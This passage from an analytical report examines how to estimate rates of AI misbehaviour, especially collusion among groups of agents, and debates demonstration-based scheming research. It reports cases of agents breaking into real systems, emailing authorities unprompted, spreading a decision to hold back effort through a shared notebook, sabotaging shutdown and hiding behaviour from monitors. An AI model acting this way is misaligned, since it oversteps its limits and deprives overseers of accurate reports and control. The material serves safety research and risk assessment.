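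They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using old Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed scores follow a bell curve.

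Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. Sampling whole replies is closer to real misuse but takes much more computation, so they tested it on a smaller scale. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it can correct for a test that is too small but not for one that leaves out the situations where the harm occurs.

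### What changes when there are several agents

Deployment simulation regenerates one turn by one model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result comes from chats between one person and one model. There is little reason to expect it to hold for a group of agents, where each reply changes what the others read next.

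The fifty insurance agents in the earlier example exchange 2,000 messages per run. If a new model proposes a pact in one of every 100,000 simulated messages, and the proposals are independent, about 2% of runs will contain at least one. The simulation does not measure how many proposals become pacts, because that depends on how the other agents answer. If the old model never proposed a pact, the sample contains no proposals for the new model to answer.

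Simulating single turns might have caught the first request for help that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it could not have shown how the other agents would respond.

A group version would need to change every step of the method:

| Step | For one model | For a group |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Random messages from users | Random group sessions, with every agent's history, instructions and permissions, and the files they share |
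| Replace | The author of the next reply | Every agent that will run on the new model, while the others keep theirs |
| Continue | For one turn | Long enough for agents to find, answer and copy one another |
| Simulate the surroundings | Tools for one agent | One consistent world for all the agents |
| Grade | The reply | The whole run, including who gained and who lost |
| Check after release | Rate per reply | Rate per group session |

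The first step may be hardest when agents from different companies interact, because neither company's records nor public data such as Moltbook posts cover the whole session.

Researchers who debug groups of agents have already built some of the tools for restarting a session partway through. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined 536 failures in three multi-agent systems and found that rebuilding the recorded session up to the point of failure and continuing from there reproduced the failures more reliably than starting again. *MASIF* (2026) restored a group's state partway through a session, corrected one agent's step and let the whole group continue. It also restarted sessions without correcting anything, a control that a forecast would need too, because a group can succeed on a second attempt by luck.

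Neither study estimates prevalence. *MASIF* uses 50 successful and 50 failed sessions for each set-up because replaying all of them would have cost too much. A forecaster who oversampled dangerous sessions would also have to reweight the results.

Simulating the environment is also harder with several agents. Simulated tools are most realistic when the new model repeats an action from the original session, because they can return the recorded result. Once one agent departs from the record, what all the others see changes too, so the record soon stops being useful. The simulation must also stay consistent across agents, so that if one deletes a shared file, another cannot open it.

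Inconsistencies could make the agents suspect that they are being evaluated. One reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists tool errors and files that have changed since the model last looked as triggers for evaluation awareness. Files change in this way all the time when several agents share a workspace.

Group tests also need many agent histories for each run. If the 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's coding simulation had come from groups of fifty agents, they would have amounted to only 1,084 group runs. Even if none of those runs contained a pact, the true rate could still be almost 0.3%. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 group runs without a pact, or 15 million agent histories. The extrapolation method used by Jones and colleagues could reduce that number if it were applied to scenarios instead of queries.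 But the probability of a pact depends on a long exchange, so testers cannot read it directly from a model's calculations. They would have to run each scenario many times to measure it.

A less demanding approach would split the problem in two. A simulation of ordinary traffic could estimate how often an agent makes the first move, such as leaving a note for other agents. Staged tests could then measure how often agents respond to such a note. Multiplying the two rates would give a rough estimate of how often a first exchange occurs, provided that the staged notes resemble real ones. The estimate would not cover what a larger group does next.

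OpenAI has begun running tests of both kinds, though not on ordinary traffic. On difficult hacking tasks similar to those in the July incident, 43% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs. In a second test, an agent with a browsing task and no internet connection could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

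OpenAI repeatedly revised the second test to draw out this behaviour, so its rates show how often the behaviour occurs in an unusually tempting situation. Because the messages were written in advance, the test measures how one agent reacts to a board and leaves out how a group would build one.

None of these tests covers agents working for the same user in the same Codex session, although OpenAI noticed such agents communicating during internal testing. Those sessions may be the most practical place to try a group simulation, because one company runs every agent and can record what each one reads and writes.

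## The dispute over demonstrations that come without rates

Nobody has measured how often groups of agents misbehave in ordinary use, so most claims about them rest on demonstrations. Researchers disagree about what a demonstration is worth without a rate. Critics say that many demonstrations lack the controls needed to support a strong claim. Defenders reply that a demonstration can warn of problems in situations that haven't arisen yet and in models that haven't been built. Other researchers look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, and expect the mechanism rather than the rate to carry over to real use. The dispute has mostly been about single models, but the experiments on groups offer a way to test each view.

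### Ape language and AI scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argue that this research repeats the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as evidence that she could combine words to express a new idea. Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs. The researchers recorded the feats that impressed them most, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

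Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to confirm these results with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations. At first the combinations seemed to follow rules. For example, Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it only 124 times.

The team changed its mind after studying three and a half hours of video, which showed that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs just before he did. Of his utterances that directly followed a teacher's, 39% repeated some or all of the teacher's signs and added nothing. These repetitions made up about 34% of all his utterances on the videos, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage. Unlike children's utterances, his didn't get longer as he grew older. Neither the teachers nor the visiting experts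 had noticed how much the teachers were prompting him. Terrace and colleagues added that Washoe might simply have named the water and then the bird.

Summerfield and colleagues see four faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, vague theories and language that attributes human motives to models. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. In another study, models deliberately did badly on a test, but only after researchers had told or trained them to.

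They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model must both finish a task no matter what and let people shut it down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers over dessert too, its wavering over shutdown is weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a real case. After a well-known experiment found that models sabotaged their own shutdown, other researchers traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

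### How well the comparison holds

Ape language research supports the case for controls more than the case for rates. Terrace had thousands of observations, but they pointed to the wrong conclusion until videos showed that the teachers had been prompting many of the signs. Counting more signs would not have exposed the error. AI researchers can check for such prompting more easily because they can save every word a model receives.

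The ape projects also had some success. A critic of Terrace in The New York Review of Books points out that Washoe taught signs to her adopted son, and that she and her companions signed to each other when no people were present. *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech* argues that a few traumatised animals could not show what their whole species was unable to do.

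Later researchers ran tighter experiments. Bastos and Krupenye, in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether one ape could keep track of imaginary things. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, Kanzi found an imaginary grape in 68.9% of trials and chose real juice over pretend juice 77.8% of the time. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that some researchers still suspect a simpler explanation. The experiment didn't test grammar, and nobody knows how many other bonobos could do the same. But if the result holds, Kanzi is an existence proof, because one animal can be enough for that if the controls are good.

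### Controls in group experiments

Group experiments need controls just as much. Without the fair tools in Zeng and Rudzicz's study, for example, the models' acceptance of unfair ones would have looked like a clear preference for cheating.

An experiment needs a control even when the rate is high. In one game in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), every model always chose to deceive another model instead of confessing. That result alone doesn't show whether the models tend to deceive in general or correctly judged that deception wins this game. Testing a version in which confessing worked as well as deceiving would help separate these explanations.

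Terrace's problem with hidden prompting recurred in the live-server study by Shapira and colleagues, where an owner mistook a prompted exchange between two agents for a spontaneous one.

Sceptics should take a group result more seriously if it persists when researchers remove hints from the prompt and disappears when they remove only its supposed cause. If the behaviour is just as common in the control group, even believers should give up the more alarming interpretation.

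### What a demonstration can show without a rate

Some researchers who stage alarming demonstrations accept most of this criticism for claims about how often something happens. They say that controls matter less when the aim is to disprove the claim that a model always behaves well, because one genuine failure is enough to disprove it.

A demonstration might also be evidence of failures outside the experiment. Similar situations may arise in real use, where, with so many users, even a rare failure will happen to somebody. The failure may also come from a flaw in training that will cause different harm elsewhere, perhaps in a later model. Both arguments assume that the finding generalises to plausible situations, which is less likely when the set-up is strange.

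The stranger the conditions a behaviour needs, the fewer deployments it can occur in. Suppose it needs four unusual conditions, each present in 1% of deployments and independent of the rest. All four will coincide in one deployment in 100 million. If it needs only one of them, it can occur in one in 100. The conditions may not be independent, however. In the Hugging Face incident, several came together because they were part of the same testing programme.

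An example with Claude Opus 4 shows how researchers can examine strangeness. Anthropic gave the model a company's internal documents and asked it to write audit logs. The model sometimes emailed the media and the FBI instead. In some versions, the documents mentioned that the company suspected its AI logging tool of helping a whistleblower and planned to shut the tool down. The model had a tool for writing logs and a separate command line with full internet access, and its instructions let it decide when and how to use them.

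In a later experiment, a researcher made this set-up less strange by combining the two tools into one and deleting the sentence about deciding how to use them, and the snitching disappeared. The researcher concluded that the behaviour requires an extremely unlikely coincidence, so the example provides very little evidence about ordinary use.

The demonstration may still provide some evidence about the model's training. To test whether Opus 4 would act on any strong hint, the researcher changed the documents to mention a security flaw that could start the mass production of paperclips. Opus 4 exploited the flaw only in rare cases, when it said it was investigating the problem. Reporting the company, unlike making paperclips, therefore seems to have fitted the character that training had given the model. The researcher considers this very weak evidence that similar training could produce models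 that act against their users when more is at stake.

The experiment has its own weakness, because the researcher used the documents that had produced the most snitching. Almost any change to a set-up chosen for extreme results will make the results less extreme, so the drop shows that the behaviour was fragile but not that strangeness had caused it.

### When an ordinary set-up looks worse

Making a situation less strange does not always make agents behave better. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused Zeng and Rudzicz's private channel when the offer called it unfair but not when the wording was neutral, so the odd wording made the model look safer. Testers should therefore try a more ordinary version of a test whether agents pass or fail it.

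An early demonstration can be a good guide to the behavior of much newer models. For example, the high prices that Fish and colleagues found with GPT-4 were a good guide to GPT-5.2's behavior. Price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena rose and fell in ways that were harder to predict.

To find out how well demonstrations predict later behaviour, someone would have to list every demonstration published by a certain date, then count how many of the demonstrated behaviours later appeared in newer models or real use. If a high share did, that would support treating new demonstrations as warnings. Without such a list, people will tend to remember the warnings that came true, such as those that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and forget the rest.

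### Looking for mechanisms

Pierucci and colleagues want experiments to explain how a group behaviour arises. Observing agents in real use can't show this, because too many things vary at once. They propose building a small simulation that produces the behaviour, then changing one rule of interaction at a time, such as which messages agents can see, whether they act in turn or how much they remember. If changing a rule changes the behaviour, that rule is probably part of the cause.

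They set three conditions for a good explanation. The proposed rules must be able to produce the behaviour, the explanation must identify the process that leads to it, and evidence from outside the simulation must support that process.

Their example concerns herding, in which agents copy one another's choices. Agents read a feed of 48 news items and chose which to endorse. The researchers reshuffled the feed for every visit and varied whether agents could see how many likes each item had. Because the order was random, the first item was on average no better than the fortieth, so any consistent preference for first place must come from the position itself.

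The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items in the feed. They chose those items more often when the items had likes, but many likes had no more effect than a few. They almost never chose items far down the feed, however many likes those items had. Anyone who controlled the feed's order could therefore direct the whole group's attention.

This result also shows that changing one rule at a time can mislead. A researcher who varied likes only on items near the bottom would wrongly conclude that likes have no effect. Researchers have to vary the rules in combination to avoid this mistake.

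### Effects that may carry over when rates do not

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this on a large scale with single models. They also work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues influenced their methods. They built 11 workplace scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They randomly varied 12 features of each scenario and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

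Their statistical model uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds of misconduct = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the baseline for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. Adding c inside the exponential multiplies the odds by exp(c). A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 50% to 67%, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100,000. A feature could therefore have the same effect on the odds in a test and in real use, even if one rate were tens of thousands of times the other.

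Järviniemi and colleagues also faced the selection problem that affects the snitching experiment. Early versions of their scenarios typically produced no misconduct, so they altered the scenarios until misconduct appeared. If researchers do this only with scenarios that threaten the model and then remove the threat, misconduct will probably fall even if the threat had no effect. This is because they kept the alterations that happened to work with the threat present. To reduce this bias, the team tested its alterations on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

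Giving the model a goal, or making its goals conflict with people's, had some of the most consistent effects. Where these features made a clear difference, they increased misconduct 92% of the time. More capable models were more sensitive to conflicting goals, but the team found no such clear trend for strategic considerations in general. The team also warns that its results may not transfer to more natural situations, partly because some models recognised they were being tested.

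Multi-agent experiments give mixed support to the idea that effects carry over from one model to another. Making one seller short-sighted lowered prices with both models that Keppo and colleagues tested, but in Chen's games the same rule could have opposite effects with different models.

Evidence for a mechanism is strong when the same change has the same effect across different models and that effect also appears in field data. The news-feed experiment does not yet meet this standard, because all its evidence comes from a simulation.

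### What models say they would do

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, rather than observing what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to how agents behave.

In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent in the same position might see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a folder of files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody would point out the opportunity or offer a choice between two answers. The agent could also take many small steps, each harmless by itself, and adjust its plan as it went.

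Anyone who uses a questionnaire as evidence about deployed agents has to assume that the model's answers match its behaviour when software gives it memory and tools, and that this behaviour is similar across the situations agents will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption, citing studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They accept that this evidence is preliminary, but argue that people who use questionnaires to judge agents' safety should have to show that this method works.

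One way to test the questionnaire would be to train some models to misbehave and check whether it detects them. If it detected them reliably across many situations and kinds of supporting software, that would be a reason to trust it more.

Questionnaires are even less informative about groups, because an agent's behaviour also depends on how the others respond. Some group experiments have a similar weakness. Zeng and Rudzicz offered models a secret tool, which is close to asking a yes-or-no question, and for most models they recorded only the answer.

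*Scheming in the wild* (2026) raises a related concern that laboratory research on scheming may reveal models' capability to scheme but not their propensity to do so. The paper looks for real incidents instead, which avoids artificial set-ups but brings back the problem of undetected cases.

### Who has to prove what

The hardest disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Some people argue that scheming could be so harmful that society should accept weaker evidence for it. Summerfield and colleagues reject this because they think letting the stakes influence how people read the evidence encourages groupthink. Opponents of strict standards, whose case Gupta and colleagues summarise, point out that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

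We can meet both concerns by estimating the probability of harm separately from its cost, then using both to decide on precautions. Suppose the fifty insurance agents imagined earlier have a 1 in 1,000 chance of forming a pact this year, and a pact would cost the insurer $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000. If keeping full message logs costs $2,000 and would prevent half of that loss, the insurer should keep them, even though a pact is very unlikely. If better evidence lowers the estimate to 1 in 10,000, the logs are no longer worth their cost.

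Similarly, Gupta and colleagues accept that evidence of a behaviour can justify monitoring and further research even without proof of its cause or consequences, but they object when people describe uncertain evidence as settled. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises treating staged misbehaviour as an early warning, not as a description of ordinary use.

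Anyone who makes a claim about whether or how often agents collude should provide evidence for it. This applies both to an insurer that says its agents will not collude and to a critic who says they often will. Neither can establish their claim by pointing out that the other lacks evidence.

Waiting for a rate might not settle the dispute either. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers in several reasonable ways, the share they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

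How long it is reasonable to wait depends partly on how hard it is to get better evidence. Adding another control group would barely delay an experiment as quick to run as Abdullah X's. Early publication is easier to defend when each run takes hours or when the harm might occur before the results are in. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early release is sometimes justified, since models can change greatly within a few months, but they think the field has favoured speed too much.

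## What risk assessments, safety cases and policy each need

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision it has to support. Risk assessors need to know which dangers deserve attention first. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, must withstand objections. Policymakers have to decide whether a measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, often before anyone has measured how common the problem is.

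### Ranking risks

An existence proof is enough to put a dynamic on the list of risks. Since July 2026, anyone who tests thousands of agents at once has had reason to list improvised message boards, however rare they are. Ranking them on that list requires estimates of their likelihood and severity.

Suppose that a pact among the fifty insurance agents imagined earlier costs the insurer $10 million, and that in one deployment in 50 the agents pay some claims twice, at a cost of $20,000. Double payment then has an expected cost of $400 per deployment. With the same laboratory result of 60 pacts in 100 runs, pacts can rank above or below double payment, depending on how often threats of shutdown occur. If threats occur in one deployment in 10,000, pacts have a prevalence of 7 in 100,000 and an expected cost of $700, so they rank higher. If threats occur in one deployment in a million, the expected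 cost of pacts drops to about $106 and they rank lower.

The choice of denominator also matters for real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Three of the incidents came from about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access. Someone about to run another hacking test with an uncertain connection should use a figure close to one in 47,000.

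### Why an average failure rate is not enough for a group

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly on a given day. The average is one failure per day however alike the agents are, as with the 30 agents imagined earlier. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If they are fully correlated, all the agents fail together on one day in 1,000.

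The difference matters when a joint failure costs more than the same number of separate ones. People and other agents can often repair the damage from one faulty agent, but there may be nobody left to do so when all of them fail. Say that a single failure costs $1,000 and a failure of the whole group costs $100 million:

| How the failures are related | Average failures per day | Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Expected daily loss |
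|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | Practically zero | $1,000 |
| 5% of each agent's risk comes from a shared cause | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | About $6,000 |
| Fully correlated | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 |

Even a little correlation changes the result. In the middle row, 95% of the risk is still independent, but five sixths of the expected loss comes from the day everything fails.

Testing agents one at a time cannot distinguish these cases. In 100,000 single-agent runs, testers would see about 100 failures whichever row was true. They would have to test whole groups, and they would need 3,000 group runs without a joint failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. A risk assessment for a group therefore needs an estimate of how failures are distributed across runs, including the worst runs, as well as the average per agent.

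Anderson calls a joint failure of this kind a "sudden turn" and describes two ways it could happen. Agents could pass a harmful idea to each other, or many agents could read the same thing, such as a file in a company's main code repository, and all react badly to it. Neither requires the agents to have planned anything. He cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

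### Misalignment that spreads after release

AI companies usually judge the risk of misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, by testing the model before deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this can miss the most plausible near-term danger. A model might behave well almost everywhere and adopt a dangerous goal only in rare situations that the tests would probably not include, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real task. The affected copy of the model could then influence others through shared code or public web pages, or by tampering with their memory files and instructions.

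Redwood thinks this is easier than long-term deception because the model would have nothing to hide at the time of the audit, so it would not have to fool its auditors. Redwood still considers the scenario quite unlikely with current models, because they are unreliable and bad at long-term planning, but it expects these limitations to disappear soon. The closest real example it gives is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

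Redwood looked at recent safety documents from five companies and found explicit discussion of this danger in only one, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which has a subsection on what limits the spread of misalignment. Redwood largely agreed with that analysis but complained that Anthropic never referred to it in the overall risk ratings later in the report. Redwood proposed adding spread between copies as a separate route to catastrophe, and assessing whether a model's motives stay the same throughout a deployment.

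Two of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concern context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. One is that the expected harm from unknown severe forms is low, and the other is that people or safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include a hidden copy of a model running inside the company, but not the spread of misalignment from copy to copy.

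Anthropic breaks each risk into three factors:

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Correlated failure makes the factors hard to estimate separately. Suppose that 99 of every 100 episodes involve one copy and would each do 1 unit of harm without safeguards, which fail to prevent 10% of it. The other episode involves 1,000 copies and would do 1,000 units of harm, of which 90% goes unprevented because the copies overwhelm the safeguards. The average episode does about 9.1 units of harm. Multiplying the average harm without safeguards (about 11 units) by the average share unprevented (about 11%) gives about 1.2, which is almost eight times too low. The formula is correct only if the last factor, the share unprevented, is averaged with each episode weighted by the harm it would do without safeguards.

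The claim about safeguards has a similar weakness. As thezvi summarises the argument, a model would have to work towards a catastrophe so often that somebody would catch it at least once. If monitors catch one attempt in ten and fifty attempts happen independently over several months, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5%. If fifty copies make the same attempt within an hour, using a trick that the monitor either always catches or always misses, the chance is 10%. Even if the monitor raises an alarm, it might be too late to stop the other copies.

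thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice, since it discovered the break-ins during its hacking tests only after OpenAI's incident had prompted a review. The company's search then missed some transcripts with internet access, including the ones that contained the fourth incident.

The August report contains a mild example of spread, which *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, describes in detail. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine old ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. Their automated scores still looked normal, and three days passed before a person opened the notebook.

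The incident is an existence proof that a decision to hold back effort can pass between agents through a shared file without setting off an alarm, although nobody was harmed and many people would sympathise with the agent's reasons. It also weakens the argument, which Redwood had anticipated, that spread is unlikely in the next deployment because nothing like it happened in earlier ones. How often it happens is still unknown, because nobody has reported how many groups of agents shared a notebook without any such effect.

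Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the same commentary, the company thought the evidence might still support "very low" but wanted to reflect greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Anderson finds the company's assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates very widespread correlated failures. Anderson also expects many of the assessment's arguments to weaken as models improve.

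Outsiders have had little chance to check the underlying evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

### What one counterexample does to a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, and one confirmed case of collusion affects them differently:

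| Claim about a group of agents | Effect of one confirmed case of collusion |
|---|---|
| They cannot collude | Defeats it |
| They do not collude unless they have a private channel | Defeats it only if they had no private channel |
| They collude in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs | Depends on the number of runs |
| Monitors stop collusion before it does harm | Defeats it only if the monitors were too late |

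If testers ordered the agents to collude, the result shows that the agents can collude, but it does not belong in a count of how often they do so in ordinary runs.

If collusion occurs in 1 run in 10,000, as claimed, testers who did 100 runs would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, so a sighting would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Testers who did 50,000 runs should expect about five cases, so a single case would be consistent with the claim.

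The rule of three can be extended to cover this. If λ is the expected number of cases in n runs, the chance of seeing one case or none is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). That falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74, so the 95% upper bound after one case is

r ≈ 4.74/n

Showing that collusion occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs if none of them contains it, and about 47,000 if one does. The developer can still make the claim after finding one case, but needs about 17,000 more runs to support it.

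A counterexample can also refute a developer's defense, such as the claim that its model attacks real systems only when it mistakes them for a simulation. In one of the four incidents described above, Claude Mythos 5 wrote several times that it believed it was in a simulation while it went to great lengths to upload a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still took offensive actions. That is enough to reject the defense for this model, even if we don't know how often it would do the same.

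Safety cases for groups of agents often depend on the claim that one agent will catch another's mistakes. If an agent goes wrong once in 100 tasks and a monitor misses one fault in 100, harm gets through in 1 task in 10,000, provided the two failures are independent. If whatever misleads the agent also misleads the monitor, harm gets through in 1 task in 100. Separate tests of the agent and the monitor would give the same results in both cases. For this reason, Anderson recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

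He also argues that developers can no longer rely on evidence that their models lack a consistent hidden goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently needed no such goal, because their shared situation was enough to lead hundreds of them to act in the same way. A safety case that excludes only long-term schemers does not rule this out.

### When failed elicitation supports a claim of inability

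In some safety cases, developers argue that a model lacks the skill to do harm, so its inclinations do not matter. They support this by trying hard to bring out the harmful behaviour and failing. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they would have been to succeed if the model had the skill.

Let s be the chance that the testers' procedure reveals a skill that is really there. If the procedure never reports a skill that is absent, a failed attempt changes the odds that the model has it as follows:

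odds after = odds before × (1 − s)

If s is 95%, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of 20, but if s is 10%, the odds hardly change. Testers can estimate s by trying the procedure on groups of agents they have trained to collude and to hide it. If it exposes 20 out of 20 such groups, s is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and a failure on the real model cuts the odds at least sevenfold. A prior probability of 1 in 2 that the model has the skill would then fall to 1 in 8 or less. Without such a check, testers can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or they failed to elicit it.

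Testers must also match the conditions of use, so they should give agents any private channels, better tools or extra training that customers could give them. They should test the agents as a group, since two agents may be able to do together what neither can do alone. They also need evidence that the model was trying to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals of a secret channel are not evidence that it couldn't use one, since they depended on how the offer was worded. Kimi K2's failure to profit from collusion is better evidence of inability because its agents were trying to collude, though stronger prompts or further training might still have enabled them to profit.

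Much of Anthropic's August assessment depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. According to thezvi, the evidence is that the models do badly when tested on reasoning without writing their thoughts down and on concealing their actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in those tests.

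The company's training may have weakened the claim. On several occasions, software that scored a model's work during training also had access to the model's private reasoning, which gives a model an incentive to write reasoning that looks good. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* notes that Mythos Preview had the most such exposure, up to 5.1% of the affected training, and that it was noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. The comparison does not establish that the exposure was the cause, but it is a reason to repeat the tests with each new model.

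### When a measure is worth its cost

Policymakers who want to act before the evidence is complete can use the same test that justified the insurer's message logs. A measure is worth taking if

P × H × s > C

where P is the probability of the harm over some period, H is its size, s is now the share of it that the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's cost over the same period. Dividing both sides by H × s gives the lowest probability that justifies the measure:

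P > C / (H × s)

This form is useful when P is unknown, because it only requires judging whether P is above a given value, not estimating P itself.

Suppose that a group of agents might do $2 billion of damage in the coming year, and that a government is considering three measures. The figures are invented:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of harm prevented | Lowest probability that justifies it |
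|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report incidents | $1 million | 20% | 0.25% |
| Companies give each large test its own isolated software store | $5 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| A ban on infrastructure shared between agents | $500 million | 80% | 31% |

An existence proof and some knowledge of how common the conditions are may be enough to convince people that the probability is above 0.25%. Incident reporting also produces the records needed to estimate P, a benefit the table leaves out. The ban would need far stronger evidence, enough to show that serious harm is likely within the year, because it would stop agents from sharing code repositories and message boards that are useful every day.

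The threshold also helps in deciding whether to wait for more research. If experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, a better estimate could change the decision about reporting, but it could not justify the ban unless all the experts were badly wrong. If 0.1% and 5% are equally likely, the average is 2.55%, ten times the threshold for reporting. The harm from waiting would therefore outweigh the benefit of a better estimate, unless the research was very quick.

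A company's own threshold will usually be higher than society's. If it would bear only 5% of the damage, it gains from reporting incidents only when the probability exceeds 5%, not 0.25%. That gap is an argument for making the cheap measures compulsory. (The measures also overlap. If isolated stores have already prevented half of the harm, the threshold for reporting doubles to 0.5%.)

Correlated failure affects H. A government that multiplies the harm from one misbehaving agent by the average number of misbehaving agents will underestimate the damage if a hundred together can do something that none could do alone.

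### What the European and Australian texts ask for

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the result in words, so a developer can comply by calling a risk "moderate" without publishing a rate or its denominator.

The code is more demanding about elicitation. Developers must use up-to-date methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and must match the effort a realistic misuser could make. These requirements suit claims about what a model can do, but not estimates of how often it will do it in ordinary use.

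The code lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the propensities that can give rise to systemic risk. A developer that took this seriously would need to test models together, because a model tested alone has no other system to collude with.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have. In the simplest case, one organisation controls all the agents. In the next, several organisations place agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. For each risk, the report identifies who can act and where nobody can.

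Their stated aims do not include estimating how often each failure occurs, and they make no policy recommendations. They chose failures partly by how strong the current evidence is, and they point out gaps in that evidence, including in methods for evaluating groups. The result is therefore an unranked list of risks with possible controls.

Who could supply the missing rates depends on the same three tiers. An insurer that runs all its own claims agents can count its runs and keep complete logs. Companies whose agents interact in one marketplace would have to pool their records, and could make pooling a condition of entry. Nobody has the total number of runs on the open internet, so a government that wanted a prevalence estimate there would first have to arrange for someone to collect the data.

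### Does governance stop collusion where alignment fails?

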